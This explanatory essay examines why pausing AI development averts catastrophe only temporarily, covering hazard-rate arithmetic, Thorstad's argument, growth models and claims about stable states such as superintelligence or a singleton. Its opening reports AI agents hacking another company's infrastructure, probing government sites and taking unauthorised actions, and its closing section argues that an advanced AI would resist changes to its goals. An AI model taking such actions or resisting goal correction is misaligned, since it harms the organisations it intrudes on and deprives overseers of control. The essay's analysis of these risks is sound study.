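# Averting a catastrophe and reaching a stable good future: why many safe outcomes are temporary

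## What is the difference between averting a catastrophe and reaching a stable good state?

Averting a catastrophe means stopping a particular disaster from happening. Reaching a stable good state means getting the world into a condition that is worth having and tends to persist. This difference is a central concern of macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale choices shape humanity's long-run future, and of longtermist philosophy, which gives great moral weight to people who do not yet exist. The main practical case in both fields is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system would be aligned, meaning that its aims and behaviour would match what its designers or humanity intend. People therefore disagree about whether to delay building it and what a delay would achieve.

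Suppose a laboratory is training an AI system and discovers that it has been breaking into other organisations' computers. The staff shut it down and erase it. That system will do no further harm, and the staff may have averted a catastrophe, but very little else has changed. The engineers remember how they built it, and the chips it ran on are still in the data centre. Investors and customers still want what it could do, and rival laboratories are working on similar systems with similar methods. Most of this would also be true if the laboratory had foreseen the trouble and never built the system, though fewer people might have learned how to build it.

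OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, came close to this case in 2026. In July, its AI agents hacked into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again and said it expected to have to "hit pause" in future too (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after OpenAI announced the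 stop. By then it had tightened its security and fixed flaws that its test agents had found (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

The pauses had some lasting effect, but the knowledge, the hardware and the competition were all still there in October. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had also paused some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions, and had restarted most of it by the beginning of September. Both companies restarted quickly even though their heads had called for a slowdown, so the pressure to continue did not depend on their enthusiasm. Condon reported that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026),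 Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that wants governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous AI, said that if humans want to stay in charge, "it will take more than a unilateral temporary pause". Aguirre has a policy to promote, but one can accept that remark and still reject a government ban.

### Three kinds of result

Shutting down the imaginary system averts a catastrophe, and nothing that happens later can undo that. But the shutdown doesn't guarantee safety afterward, because the laboratory could erase the system and start training its successor the same day.

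If the laboratory stops for a while instead, it produces a temporary safe state, meaning a condition with little immediate danger that nobody expects to last. OpenAI's most capable training runs could not cause an incident while they were off. Unlike an averted event, such a state has to be judged by how long it lasts, what people do with the time, and what the world looks like when the state ends.

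A laboratory cannot bring about a stable good state by switching off its own machine, because everyone else remains free to carry on. Some writers have looked for a single action decisive enough to change that, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. Others expect any lasting solution to consist of institutions and habits that take decades to build.

In one kind of situation, averting a catastrophe and reaching a good state are the same thing. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a simple model in which the future will go one of two ways, one much better than the other, with neither close to certain. Anything that makes the better future more likely makes the worse one less likely by the same amount, so reducing risk and increasing hope are the same activity. If building superintelligence had only two such outcomes, and humanity were already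 committed to one or the other, averting the disaster would mean reaching the good outcome. But the laboratory that shuts down its system has avoided the bad outcome only for now, and both outcomes are still possible.

### Safe, stable and good are separate properties

A condition is safe if there is little danger of disaster while it lasts, stable if it tends to persist, and good if life in it goes well and people achieve much of what they could. A condition can have any one of these properties without the others.

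| Condition of the world | Safe? | Stable? | Good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short pause in AI development | Fairly | No | Undecided |
| Prosperity with growing technological dangers | No | No | Largely |
| A long nuclear standoff | No | Yes | Mixed |
| A permanent global dictatorship that controls all dangerous technology | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human extinction | Nothing left to endanger | Yes | No |
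| A flourishing civilisation with lasting safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An arrangement can be very hard to dislodge and still carry a serious risk of disaster the whole time, so persistence is poor evidence of safety. The nuclear standoff outlasted the Cuban Missile Crisis by decades, yet President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during that crisis at between one in three and even, an estimate that Greaves cites.

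Prosperity is not good evidence of stability either. The philosopher Toby Ord said in an interview with Fitch that the benefits of technology as a whole have far exceeded its everyday risks, and pointed to long rises in life expectancy and income. But he worries that the same growth in technological power has produced dangers on a scale that humanity has never had to manage.

Extinction is the clearest case of a state that is stable and bad. No further catastrophe can befall an extinct species, so a planner who cared only about minimising future disasters would have to rate extinction as perfectly safe. Safety therefore has to mean protecting something of value, and bare survival is too low a standard. A dictatorship that inspected every laboratory on Earth might be excellent at preventing engineered plagues and rogue AI, but it could still be a bad outcome.

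### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Extinction and permanent dictatorship both count as existential catastrophes in the literature. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) describes losing humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures" and sorts these futures into three kinds: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. As an example of the second kind, Ord described to Fitch a catastrophe so damaging to the environment that the survivors could never rebuild civilisation and lived as foragers from then on.

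Greaves gives several reasons not to define the term by extinction alone. Extinction is eventually inevitable, given the physics of the universe, so only a premature end could be a catastrophe. It also would not obviously be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* gave way to successors with the same capacity for intelligence and feeling. Finally, a definition by extinction leaves out collapse and tyranny, which may be about as bad.

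The harder disagreement is over what a catastrophe destroys. One answer is the value that the future would actually have contained. On that view, nobody can identify an existential catastrophe when it happens. A world dictatorship that looks permanent but falls after ten years turns out not to have been one. The view also has the odd implication that helping a stranger across the road was an existential catastrophe if it led, through some untraceable chain of births and meetings, to a tyranny a century later.

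A second candidate is expected value, the average of how good the future might be, weighted by how likely each possibility is. On this definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of that expected value. Greaves suggests that either nine-tenths or half would be a reasonable fraction, since the concept is vague.

Most authors, including Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, talk about lost potential instead. Greaves objects to the most literal reading of this with a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the takeover has destroyed none of it, because the regime could still be overthrown. That seems plainly wrong. Greaves grants that the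 argument is not conclusive, but concludes that talk of potential works only when it amounts to talk of expected value.

Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which the world returns to normal by 2200. The loss could be as large as the loss from extinction, but it is temporary. Anyone who wants "existential catastrophe" to refer to the dangers people actually worry about may wish to exclude this case. Bostrom's definition explicitly excludes it, and Ord's is intended to. Permanence matters most for the question of lasting safety, so a serviceable definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. As the escape hatch shows, "permanently" has to allow for a small chance of recovery.

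In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes power and a resistance forms, hoping to bring it down within a generation. Only the inner circle knows that advanced AI has made the regime impossible to remove. Greaves uses the case to argue that, on the most natural view, the catastrophe occurs at the takeover and not when people find out. The case also shows that people may not know how stable their situation is. This can be true of safe periods too, since a quiet decade feels much the same whether a danger has ended or will return.

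### Existential security and Ord's three stages

Ord calls lasting safety existential security, which he defines as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". A global pause in AI development might make the risk from AI low for a year or two, but that would not be existential security unless there were some reason to expect the risk to remain low afterwards. The EA Forum entry *Existential security* defines the term more briefly as a "stable state of negligible existential risk". Ord does not require zero risk, which he regards as an impossible and perhaps counterproductive target. But he does not think it is enough to hold risk at a modest fixed level, because even a small risk accumulates if it never falls.

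Existential security is the first of three stages in what Ord calls a grand strategy for humanity. The second is the long reflection, a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best, and only then do they try to realise humanity's potential. The order implies that existential security is safe and stable but not yet a stable good state. People still have to work out what is good, though they can do so without the threat of disaster. The stages may not separate so neatly, because measures strong enough to make the world secure, such as worldwide policing of dangerous technology, could settle much of what the reflection was meant to decide.

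Ord divides the first stage into two tasks. Preserving humanity's potential means getting out of immediate danger, so that humanity does not fail in the next few decades. Protecting it means building safeguards that make later failure very unlikely. Ord compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. He thinks institutions that take each new risk seriously from its onset would be enough for the second task, without anyone having to foresee every future danger. People can work on both tasks at once.

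Shutting down a dangerous AI system is purely preservation. The security measures that OpenAI adopted during its pauses are harder to classify. They remain in place after the incident that prompted them, which is a step towards protection, but they cover only one company and last only as long as that company chooses to pay for them. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

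### Failure can be final, while safety needs upkeep

A permanent failure needs to happen only once, while safety, in any form that people have so far achieved, has to be maintained year after year by everyone who is in a position to cause the disaster. If a laboratory catches ten dangerous systems and misses the eleventh, it has averted ten disasters, but the eleventh can still cause a permanent failure if it is bad enough.

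The asymmetry also rules out learning by trial and error, which Ord told Fitch is how humanity has mostly learned to manage its technologies. Something goes wrong, people investigate, and the visible damage creates the political will to change. OpenAI followed this pattern over the summer, when it investigated an embarrassing but recoverable incident and tightened its controls. After an existential catastrophe, Ord said, "we won't have a next time". Nobody can measure the odds of such a catastrophe through repeated experiments either, so decisions have to rest on indirect evidence and a kind of conjecture that scientists are less comfortable with.

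The strength of the asymmetry depends on two assumptions. The first is that the bad outcomes are inescapable, which is certain enough for extinction but a matter of degree for dictatorships. The second is that every safe condition can be lost. If some good state were as hard to leave as extinction, humanity would have to reach it only once, and Ord's task of protection can be read as an attempt to get as close to that as possible. Ord also warned that institutions trying to ensure humanity never fails, even once, might overreach and leave its potential "diminished in a different way".

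## How much does averting one catastrophe achieve if the danger continues?

Because one catastrophe can be final, the long-run benefit of averting any single one depends on the dangers that follow. Suppose humanity faces the same chance *r* of existential catastrophe in every century. Statisticians call this chance, given survival so far, a hazard rate. The probability of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, two centuries (1 − *r*)², and *n* centuries (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

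In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century was about 1 in 6. This was a personal judgement about one century, and Ord hopes later centuries will be much safer, so the figure is only an illustration here. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries and about a 1 in 83 million chance of surviving a hundred.

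Suppose people halve the first century's risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 12, while the risk in every later century stays at 1 in 6. People alive in the first century would benefit a great deal, since their chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 83% to 92%. But the chance of surviving ten centuries would rise only from about 16% to about 18%, because the other nine centuries would be as dangerous as before. Even removing the first century's risk altogether would raise it only to about 19%.

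### What it takes to survive indefinitely

Humanity's prospects are much better if the risk keeps falling. If it starts at 1 in 6 and halves every century, to 1 in 12, then 1 in 24, and so on, humanity has about a 70% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

This works because the hazards add up to a finite total, in this case one third. When a hazard *r* is small, the chance of surviving it, 1 − *r*, is very close to e^(−*r*), where e is about 2.718. The chance of surviving many such hazards is therefore roughly e raised to minus their sum. Some chance of permanent survival remains if that sum is finite, but the chance falls to zero if the sum grows without limit. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the same condition for risk that varies continuously. It defines cumulative risk, *X*, as the area under the hazard rate curve, and the chance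 of permanent survival is exactly e^(−*X*).

Even if the risk falls every century, it can fall too slowly for humanity to survive indefinitely. If the risk were 1 in 6 in the first century, 1 in 12 in the second, 1 in 18 in the third and so on, humanity would have about a 28% chance of lasting a thousand centuries and a 9% chance of lasting a million. Its chance of survival would keep falling towards zero because the sum of the risks would grow without limit.

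Ord makes the same point with smaller numbers. At a steady risk of 1% per century, far below 1 in 6, humanity would still last only about a hundred more centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be better than 90%. This is why Ord insists that existential security means low risk that stays low. A tiny constant risk would also suffice if the future has an end. A risk of one in a billion per century adds up to only about 1% over a billion years.

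### A halt can add years without improving the odds

So far the world has simply survived or failed. To see what a halt to dangerous work achieves, it helps to add the possibility of success. Imagine that the world is always in one of four states:

- **Danger.** Someone could cause an existential catastrophe at any time.
- **Holding.** The dangerous work has stopped, and the world is safe while the halt lasts.
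- **Catastrophe.** The world never leaves this state once it has entered it.
- **Security.** The world never leaves this state either.

The last two are absorbing states, the mathematical term for states with no way out.

Leave the holding state aside for a moment. Each year in danger, the world moves to catastrophe with probability *p* and to security with probability *q*, and otherwise stays in danger. Let *x* be the chance that it eventually reaches security. It may get there this year, with probability *q*. Or it may still be in danger next year, with probability 1 − *p* − *q*, and then its chance of eventual security is *x* again. So

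*x* = *q* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*x*, which gives *x* = *q*/(*p* + *q*).

If *p* and *q* are both 1%, the world has a 50% chance of reaching security and spends an average of 50 years in danger before its fate is settled.

Suppose the world halts for twenty years and then returns to exactly the same danger. Its chance of eventual security is 50% both when the halt begins and when it ends. Repeated halts don't change that chance either. If each year in danger brings a 5% chance of a new halt, and halts last ten years on average, the world will on average go through two or three of them and take 75 years instead of 50 to reach either security or catastrophe.

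A planner who looked only fifty years ahead would overestimate what a halt achieves. A twenty-year halt at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe within fifty years from about 32% to about 23%, but only by moving nine percentage points of risk beyond the fifty-year mark. The halt delays both the danger and the chance of reaching security by twenty years, so it doesn't change the long-run odds of either. The twenty years are still worth having for the people who live through them.

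To improve the odds, a halt has to change something that outlasts it. Researchers might use the time to work out how to build the technology safely, so that *q* is 3% a year afterwards. But a halt might also worsen the odds if chips and ideas pile up (an overhang) and rivals rush when it ends, so that *p* rises to 2%. Or the halt may lead directly to security because researchers or diplomats finish their work while it lasts. If half of all halts end that way and the rest lapse into the original danger, from which the chance of reaching security is 50%, the overall chance of security is 50% plus half of 50%, which is 75%.

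| What happens | Chance of eventual security |
|---|---|
| No halt, with *p* and *q* both 1% | 50% |
| A halt that lapses into the same danger | 50% |
| A halt that raises *q* to 3% afterwards | 75% |
| A halt that raises *p* to 2% afterwards | 33% |
| A halt that does both | 60% |
| A halt as likely to lead to security as to lapse | 75% |

In the first five rows, the final odds depend only on the ratio of *q* to *p*, so a halt that doubles both leaves those odds unchanged. The last row assumes only one halt. If, after a lapse, the world had a 5% chance each year of starting another halt, the figure would be about 89%.

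OpenAI's pauses in 2026 look most like the second row, with a small improvement. The company tightened its security before it resumed training, which may have made a later disaster slightly less likely. If that had cut *p* for the whole world from 1% to 0.9%, the chance of reaching security would have risen from 50% to about 53%, a very large gain from a few weeks' delay. One company's changes surely had a much smaller effect.

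The model's percentages are invented, and it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the annual chances stay constant unless a halt changes them, and that nothing goes wrong during a halt. If other dangers carried a 0.1% annual risk during a ten-year halt that changed nothing else, the chance of security would fall from 50% to about 49.5%. The model also treats security as permanent and doesn't distinguish a free and flourishing secure world from a miserable one.

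### Thorstad's argument

The same kind of arithmetic bears on how much averting a catastrophe is worth. Many longtermists believe that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, because humanity could otherwise survive for billions of years. Many of them also believe that the risk this century is very high. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the second belief usually weakens the first.

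Thorstad begins with a simple model, which he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and the only catastrophe is extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one safe century if the risk is 20% per century, but almost a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

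Suppose now that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of catastrophe this century falls by *f* × *r*. In the cases where this saves humanity, what it saves is the present century, worth *v*, plus the future from the next century onwards, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. These add up to *v*/*r*. The benefit is therefore

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

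The level of risk cancels out, so halving a risk of 20% is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it saves is shorter on average. Since *f*, the fraction of this century's risk that is removed, cannot be more than 1, even eliminating that risk is worth no more than one century.

A century of human life is enormously valuable, so this argument doesn't imply that preventing catastrophes is a waste of effort. It challenges the claim that tiny reductions in risk outweigh almost everything else. On the simple model, cutting the risk by one trillionth is worth one trillionth as much as a century of human life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might well be worth more.

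When the risk of catastrophe stays high, reducing it has limited value even if we measure the reduction differently or assume that the future improves. Measured in percentage points, a one-point reduction is worth less in a more dangerous world. If each century is better than the last, the stakes rise, but a high risk cancels most of the increase. Thorstad considers a future whose value grows with the square of the number of centuries, and finds that a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth only 4.5 times the present century. The same proportional cut in a 0.02% risk would be worth about five million times the present century. If all centuries are equally valuable, even an action that cut a 20% risk by 10% in every century would be worth only five-ninths of the present century.

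### Why large stakes depend on an end to the danger

Thorstad thinks the one good way to reconcile high present risk with astronomical stakes is to suppose that the danger is temporary. This is called the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that risk is high now because humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself, but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If so, averting a catastrophe during that period may save all the safe centuries that follow.

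The value of averting one catastrophe depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how safe the world is afterwards. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20% per century while the danger lasts. The figures are multiples of one century's value.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
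|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but who will have a long and happy life if they survive it, should do a great deal to get through the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted all year, they would almost certainly die, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time they had left. Thorstad thinks a long time of perils would put humanity in the same position as someone who faces that risk all year.

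The usual explanation for the present risk is that people keep inventing more powerful technologies, and the simplest prediction from that is that the risk will grow. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will end the danger by becoming wiser. Thorstad replies that they give few details, and that the familiar kinds of progress are too weak. For example, world unity would make governments care about everybody instead of only their own citizens. But China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so their governments would care about less than seven times as many people as they do now, which is far short of the improvement needed to end the danger.

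Thorstad is also unconvinced by plans to settle other planets. Such settlements would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century. Colonists on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be better protected, but people will not build those for many millennia.

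The forum post *Duration of the time of perils* quotes more specific reasons for optimism from the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects the rate of catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation could make people immune to biological attack. Advanced technology could protect neutral countries from the effects of a nuclear winter, and local production could let industry regrow after a disruption. Shulman's list is a better answer than a general appeal to wisdom because each item describes a way of surviving a particular danger. It is less reassuring about intelligent adversaries, which could look for ways around the barriers.

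Defenders of astronomical stakes can also reply that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. If no achievable arrangement of society makes the risk very low, humanity's future will be fairly short whatever anyone does now, so the stakes come almost entirely from the case where one does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance that it never ends. A 10% cut in this century's risk then adds about 16 centuries to humanity's future on average. Even if the chance that the danger falls is only 1%, the cut adds about 1.7 centuries.

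The arithmetic in this reply seems right to me, and sensible people often act on a 10% chance. But if the chance were one in a billion, the case would rest on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast reward, and many philosophers distrust conclusions reached that way. The reply also does not change the structure of Thorstad's argument, since all the additional value comes from the possibility that the danger ends.

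A second reply is that AI could end the dangerous period. Nick Bostrom has suggested that a single authority with superintelligent help might be able to manage every other existential risk. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. That is reasonable, but it means he explains his doubts about wisdom, growth and space without addressing the route that matters most to people who worry about AI. Many of them expect superintelligence within decades, and a dangerous period that short would belong at the far left of the table, or beyond its left edge. It is much less clear whether the risk afterwards would be low. In the four-state model, AI may be the largest contributor to both *p* and *q*.

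### Could economic growth end the danger?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe another way the danger could end, and it counts against slowing technology down. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, and technology passes through each level once as it advances. The risk at each level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time the world spends there. A stretch of development with a risk of 0.1% a year adds about ten percentage points to cumulative risk if it takes a century, and about five if it takes fifty years.

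Faster progress can therefore make the next decade more dangerous, by bringing risky inventions forward, and still lower the risk over the whole future. But if hazards never fall fast enough, catastrophe is certain anyway and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Permanent stagnation is worst, because it keeps the hazard rate at a positive level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924. Each year might be less dangerous than a year now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again. If this happened often enough, one repetition would presumably end in disaster.

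None of that explains why the hazard rate should fall. For this they add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for the sake of safety. The hazard rate becomes

constant × *A*^α × *x*^β,

where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the fraction of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. New technology makes the world more dangerous if *x* stays the same, and lowering *x* makes it safer. The model requires β to be larger than α, which means that people could reduce the danger by keeping their consumption level and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

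While people are poor, extra consumption matters so much to them that the planner gives up none of it, and the hazard rate rises. As they grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so the planner spends an increasing share on safety and the hazard rate eventually begins to fall. This can happen even if the planner cares little about distant generations. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution.

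Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially and its total over time is finite, so humanity may survive indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to one divided by time, as in the series of 1 in 6, 1 in 12 and 1 in 18, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate levels off and catastrophe is also eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concentrate on values above 1, partly because these fit the economic evidence.

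A simulation with γ at 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives about a 65% chance of permanent survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The 65% is not a forecast, because some of the numbers, including the date at which risk begins to fall, were chosen to produce a clear illustration.

### What changes if the danger lies in the experiments

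The argument for speed depends on the danger coming from the state the world is in (state risk). Danger can also come from taking a new step, such as switching on an untested AI system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and it changes the result.

Suppose the future contains ten risky experiments, each with a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe no matter when people perform it. Doing them all in ten years is then as dangerous as doing them in a hundred. Stopping permanently before the first one would avoid the danger entirely, provided the world were otherwise safe. Speed does change the total risk if performing several experiments at once makes them more or less dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this with an exponent, ζ, on the rate of progress. Without any change in policy, acceleration raises cumulative risk when ζ is above 1 (experiments are more dangerous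 together), lowers it when ζ is below 1 (they are less dangerous together), and has no effect when ζ is 1.

A planner who responds to the danger can raise that threshold. Once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). This result depends partly on the assumption that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. That is reasonable for a programme that monitors waste water for new diseases, but much less so for safety equipment that every laboratory needs separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and describe the effect of acceleration on transition risk as ambiguous.

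In the newest version of the paper, the main conclusion is still that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). According to a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, transition risk can set an upper limit on the safest growth rate, but that rate remains above zero if there is any state risk at all. This is a strong argument against permanently stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one against temporarily halting one technology, which is what most proposals for an AI pause involve.

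In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner listed three assumptions needed to apply the model to AI. The first is that AI would speed up technology in general. The second is that the danger would come mainly from the state of technology, or at least would not rise much more than proportionally with the speed of progress. The third is that policymakers would balance consumption against safety optimally. Anyone who accepts all three should prefer faster AI development, even if they care only about survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI research.

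In the four-state model, the effect of faster technological progress depends on what determines *p* and *q*. Suppose again that both are 1% a year, which gives a 50% chance of reaching security. If *p* comes from weapons that already exist and *q* depends on new technology, doubling the speed of progress doubles only *q* and raises that chance to 67%. If both depend on new technology, both double and the chance stays at 50%. If *p* depends on new technology but *q* depends on treaties or safety research that cannot go any faster, only *p* doubles and the chance falls to 33%. I suspect that much of the disagreement over pausing AI is about which of these cases is closest to the truth.

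In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of the unfavourable case, safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology. If technology grows slowly, the hazards can add up to a finite total, and humanity may survive. If it grows faster, safety policy falls behind, the total becomes infinite, and the chance of survival drops to zero.

The assumption of optimal policy is the hardest to accept. Thorstad notes that safety is a global public good, which every country would prefer others to pay for, and that elections reward short-term results. Greater wealth may not do much to reduce rivalry either. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early version of the model, argued that the fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". The United States and China are both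 far richer than they were fifty years ago, and both are still interested in military AI.

Safety research can also create dangers. Thorstad gives the example of a system for deflecting asteroids, which could also push one towards the Earth. An early version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, includes a pessimistic case in which risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less. In that case, "it may be impossible to avert an eventual existential catastrophe".

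### Going through the dangerous period again

In all of these arguments, humanity gets through the time of perils only once. But a civilisation that had survived the arrival of superintelligence could still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered plague that killed most people and set technology back by a century or more. The survivors would probably rebuild and eventually develop advanced AI again. They would then face the same danger a second time, perhaps without the knowledge that had helped their ancestors.

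Let *p* now stand for the chance of existential catastrophe during one whole passage through the dangerous period, and *s* for the chance that a setback follows a successful passage. If every passage is equally dangerous, the chance *E* of eventual catastrophe satisfies

*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *s* × *E*, which gives *E* = *p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)*s*).

If *p* is 1 in 6, the total risk rises from about 17% to 18% when *s* is 10%, and to about 29% when *s* is 50%.

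The effect on particular dangers can be larger. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at only about 1 in 1,000, because a war would probably leave many survivors. But suppose there is a 5% chance that a war destroys advanced civilisation after superintelligence has arrived, and a 10% chance that the survivors fail when they build superintelligence again. This adds half a percentage point of existential risk, five times the direct risk. A disaster that looks recoverable may therefore matter to the long run mainly because the survivors would have to build superintelligence again.

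The second passage might not be as dangerous as the first. If the first one succeeded by luck, the survivors would need to be lucky again. If it succeeded because aligning AI turned out to be easy, it would probably be easy the next time too. The survivors might also be more careful, or they might be poorer, more divided and short of easily mined resources.

The formula depends on some successful passages never being undone. If a secure world faced the same small chance of a setback in every century for ever, it would keep returning to danger until one passage failed. Catastrophe would then be the only absorbing state. So for safety to last, the risk of setbacks must also fall over time, fast enough that its sum over all future centuries is finite.

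## What would count as a lasting solution?

The four-state model assumed a secure condition that the world never leaves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have suggested what that condition might be. Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment that Yudkowsky largely wrote, sets out their claim that intelligent life from Earth has two possible stable states, extinction and superintelligence. If intelligent life dies out, it probably won't arise on Earth again, especially if it wrecks the ecosphere in the process. If it becomes superintelligent, it will presumably spread through the universe and stay superintelligent for as long as physics allows. Every other state is temporary, they argue, and civilisation will eventually end up in one of these two.

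The claim is that reaching superintelligence would settle the future, not that it would make the future good. "Superintelligence" here covers both a flourishing civilisation and a machine that turns the galaxies into paperclips, the field's stock example of a worthless goal.

### What else could last?

Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, considers two other candidates. One is a civilisation that collapses and recovers in an endless cycle. The cause of the collapses would have to recur in every advanced civilisation despite every attempt to prevent it, yet never kill everyone. Bostrom doubts that such a balance would last indefinitely. After enough cycles, a collapse would kill everyone or a civilisation would escape the pattern.

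The other candidate is a plateau, where technology stops advancing not far above its present level. Bostrom knows of no physical law that would stop it there. Difficulty alone wouldn't either, because if progress consists of many feasible steps, difficulty only delays it. He allows one exception, that further progress might require hugely complex systems that nobody can build by trial and error or test piece by piece. Engineers have built today's AI largely by trial and error, so the exception looks weaker for AI than it might for other technologies. Bostrom asks sceptics whether they doubt that a technology is feasible or only that it will come soon, and whether "never" means not in 50 years or not in 10,000.

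A more plausible third stable state is a singleton, a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. Bostrom (2009) describes it in a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*. In the past, a country that halted its growth risked invasion by countries that had kept growing. A singleton would have no outside competitors, and new surveillance technology might protect it from revolt. It could perhaps keep civilisation from reaching superintelligence for a very long time.

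Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* bases a version of the claim on capabilities. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains his "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A civilisation is above the threshold if its abilities would let it take over much of the accessible universe, provided it was patient, careful about existential risk, internally coordinated and unopposed. The threshold appears to be low, and human intelligence is already above it. If that is right, humanity lacks unity and patience more than it lacks intelligence. A wise singleton might still build superintelligence, but it could spend ten thousand years preparing.

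"Eventually" could also mean a very long time. Suppose a civilisation in the middle has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of falling into one of the two stable states. It will stay in the middle for 100,000 years on average, which is temporary but would still please most planners. If the chance of leaving shrank fast enough, the civilisation might never leave. The claim that it must end up in one of the two states assumes that people never get much better at staying in the middle.

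The superintelligent state, too, may be less secure than the claim suggests. It depends on great intelligence bringing equally great power, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions in a review quoted in the reading guide. Davis points out that the large growth in brain size before humans appeared brought no such gain in power. Several superintelligences might also fight one another. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, treats safety from powerful technology as a recurring challenge, with superintelligence as one case among many. If he is right, a civilisation that survives superintelligence will still face dangers from later technologies.

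### Would an advanced agent keep its goals?

Arbital adds that any sufficiently advanced agent is very likely to have stable motivations. The usual reasoning is that an agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. An AI that wants paperclips can predict that there would be fewer of them if it came to want staples instead. It therefore has a reason to avoid the change and to make sure its successors also want paperclips. This argument is grounds for hope as well as alarm, because a benevolent AI would have the same kind of reason to stay benevolent.

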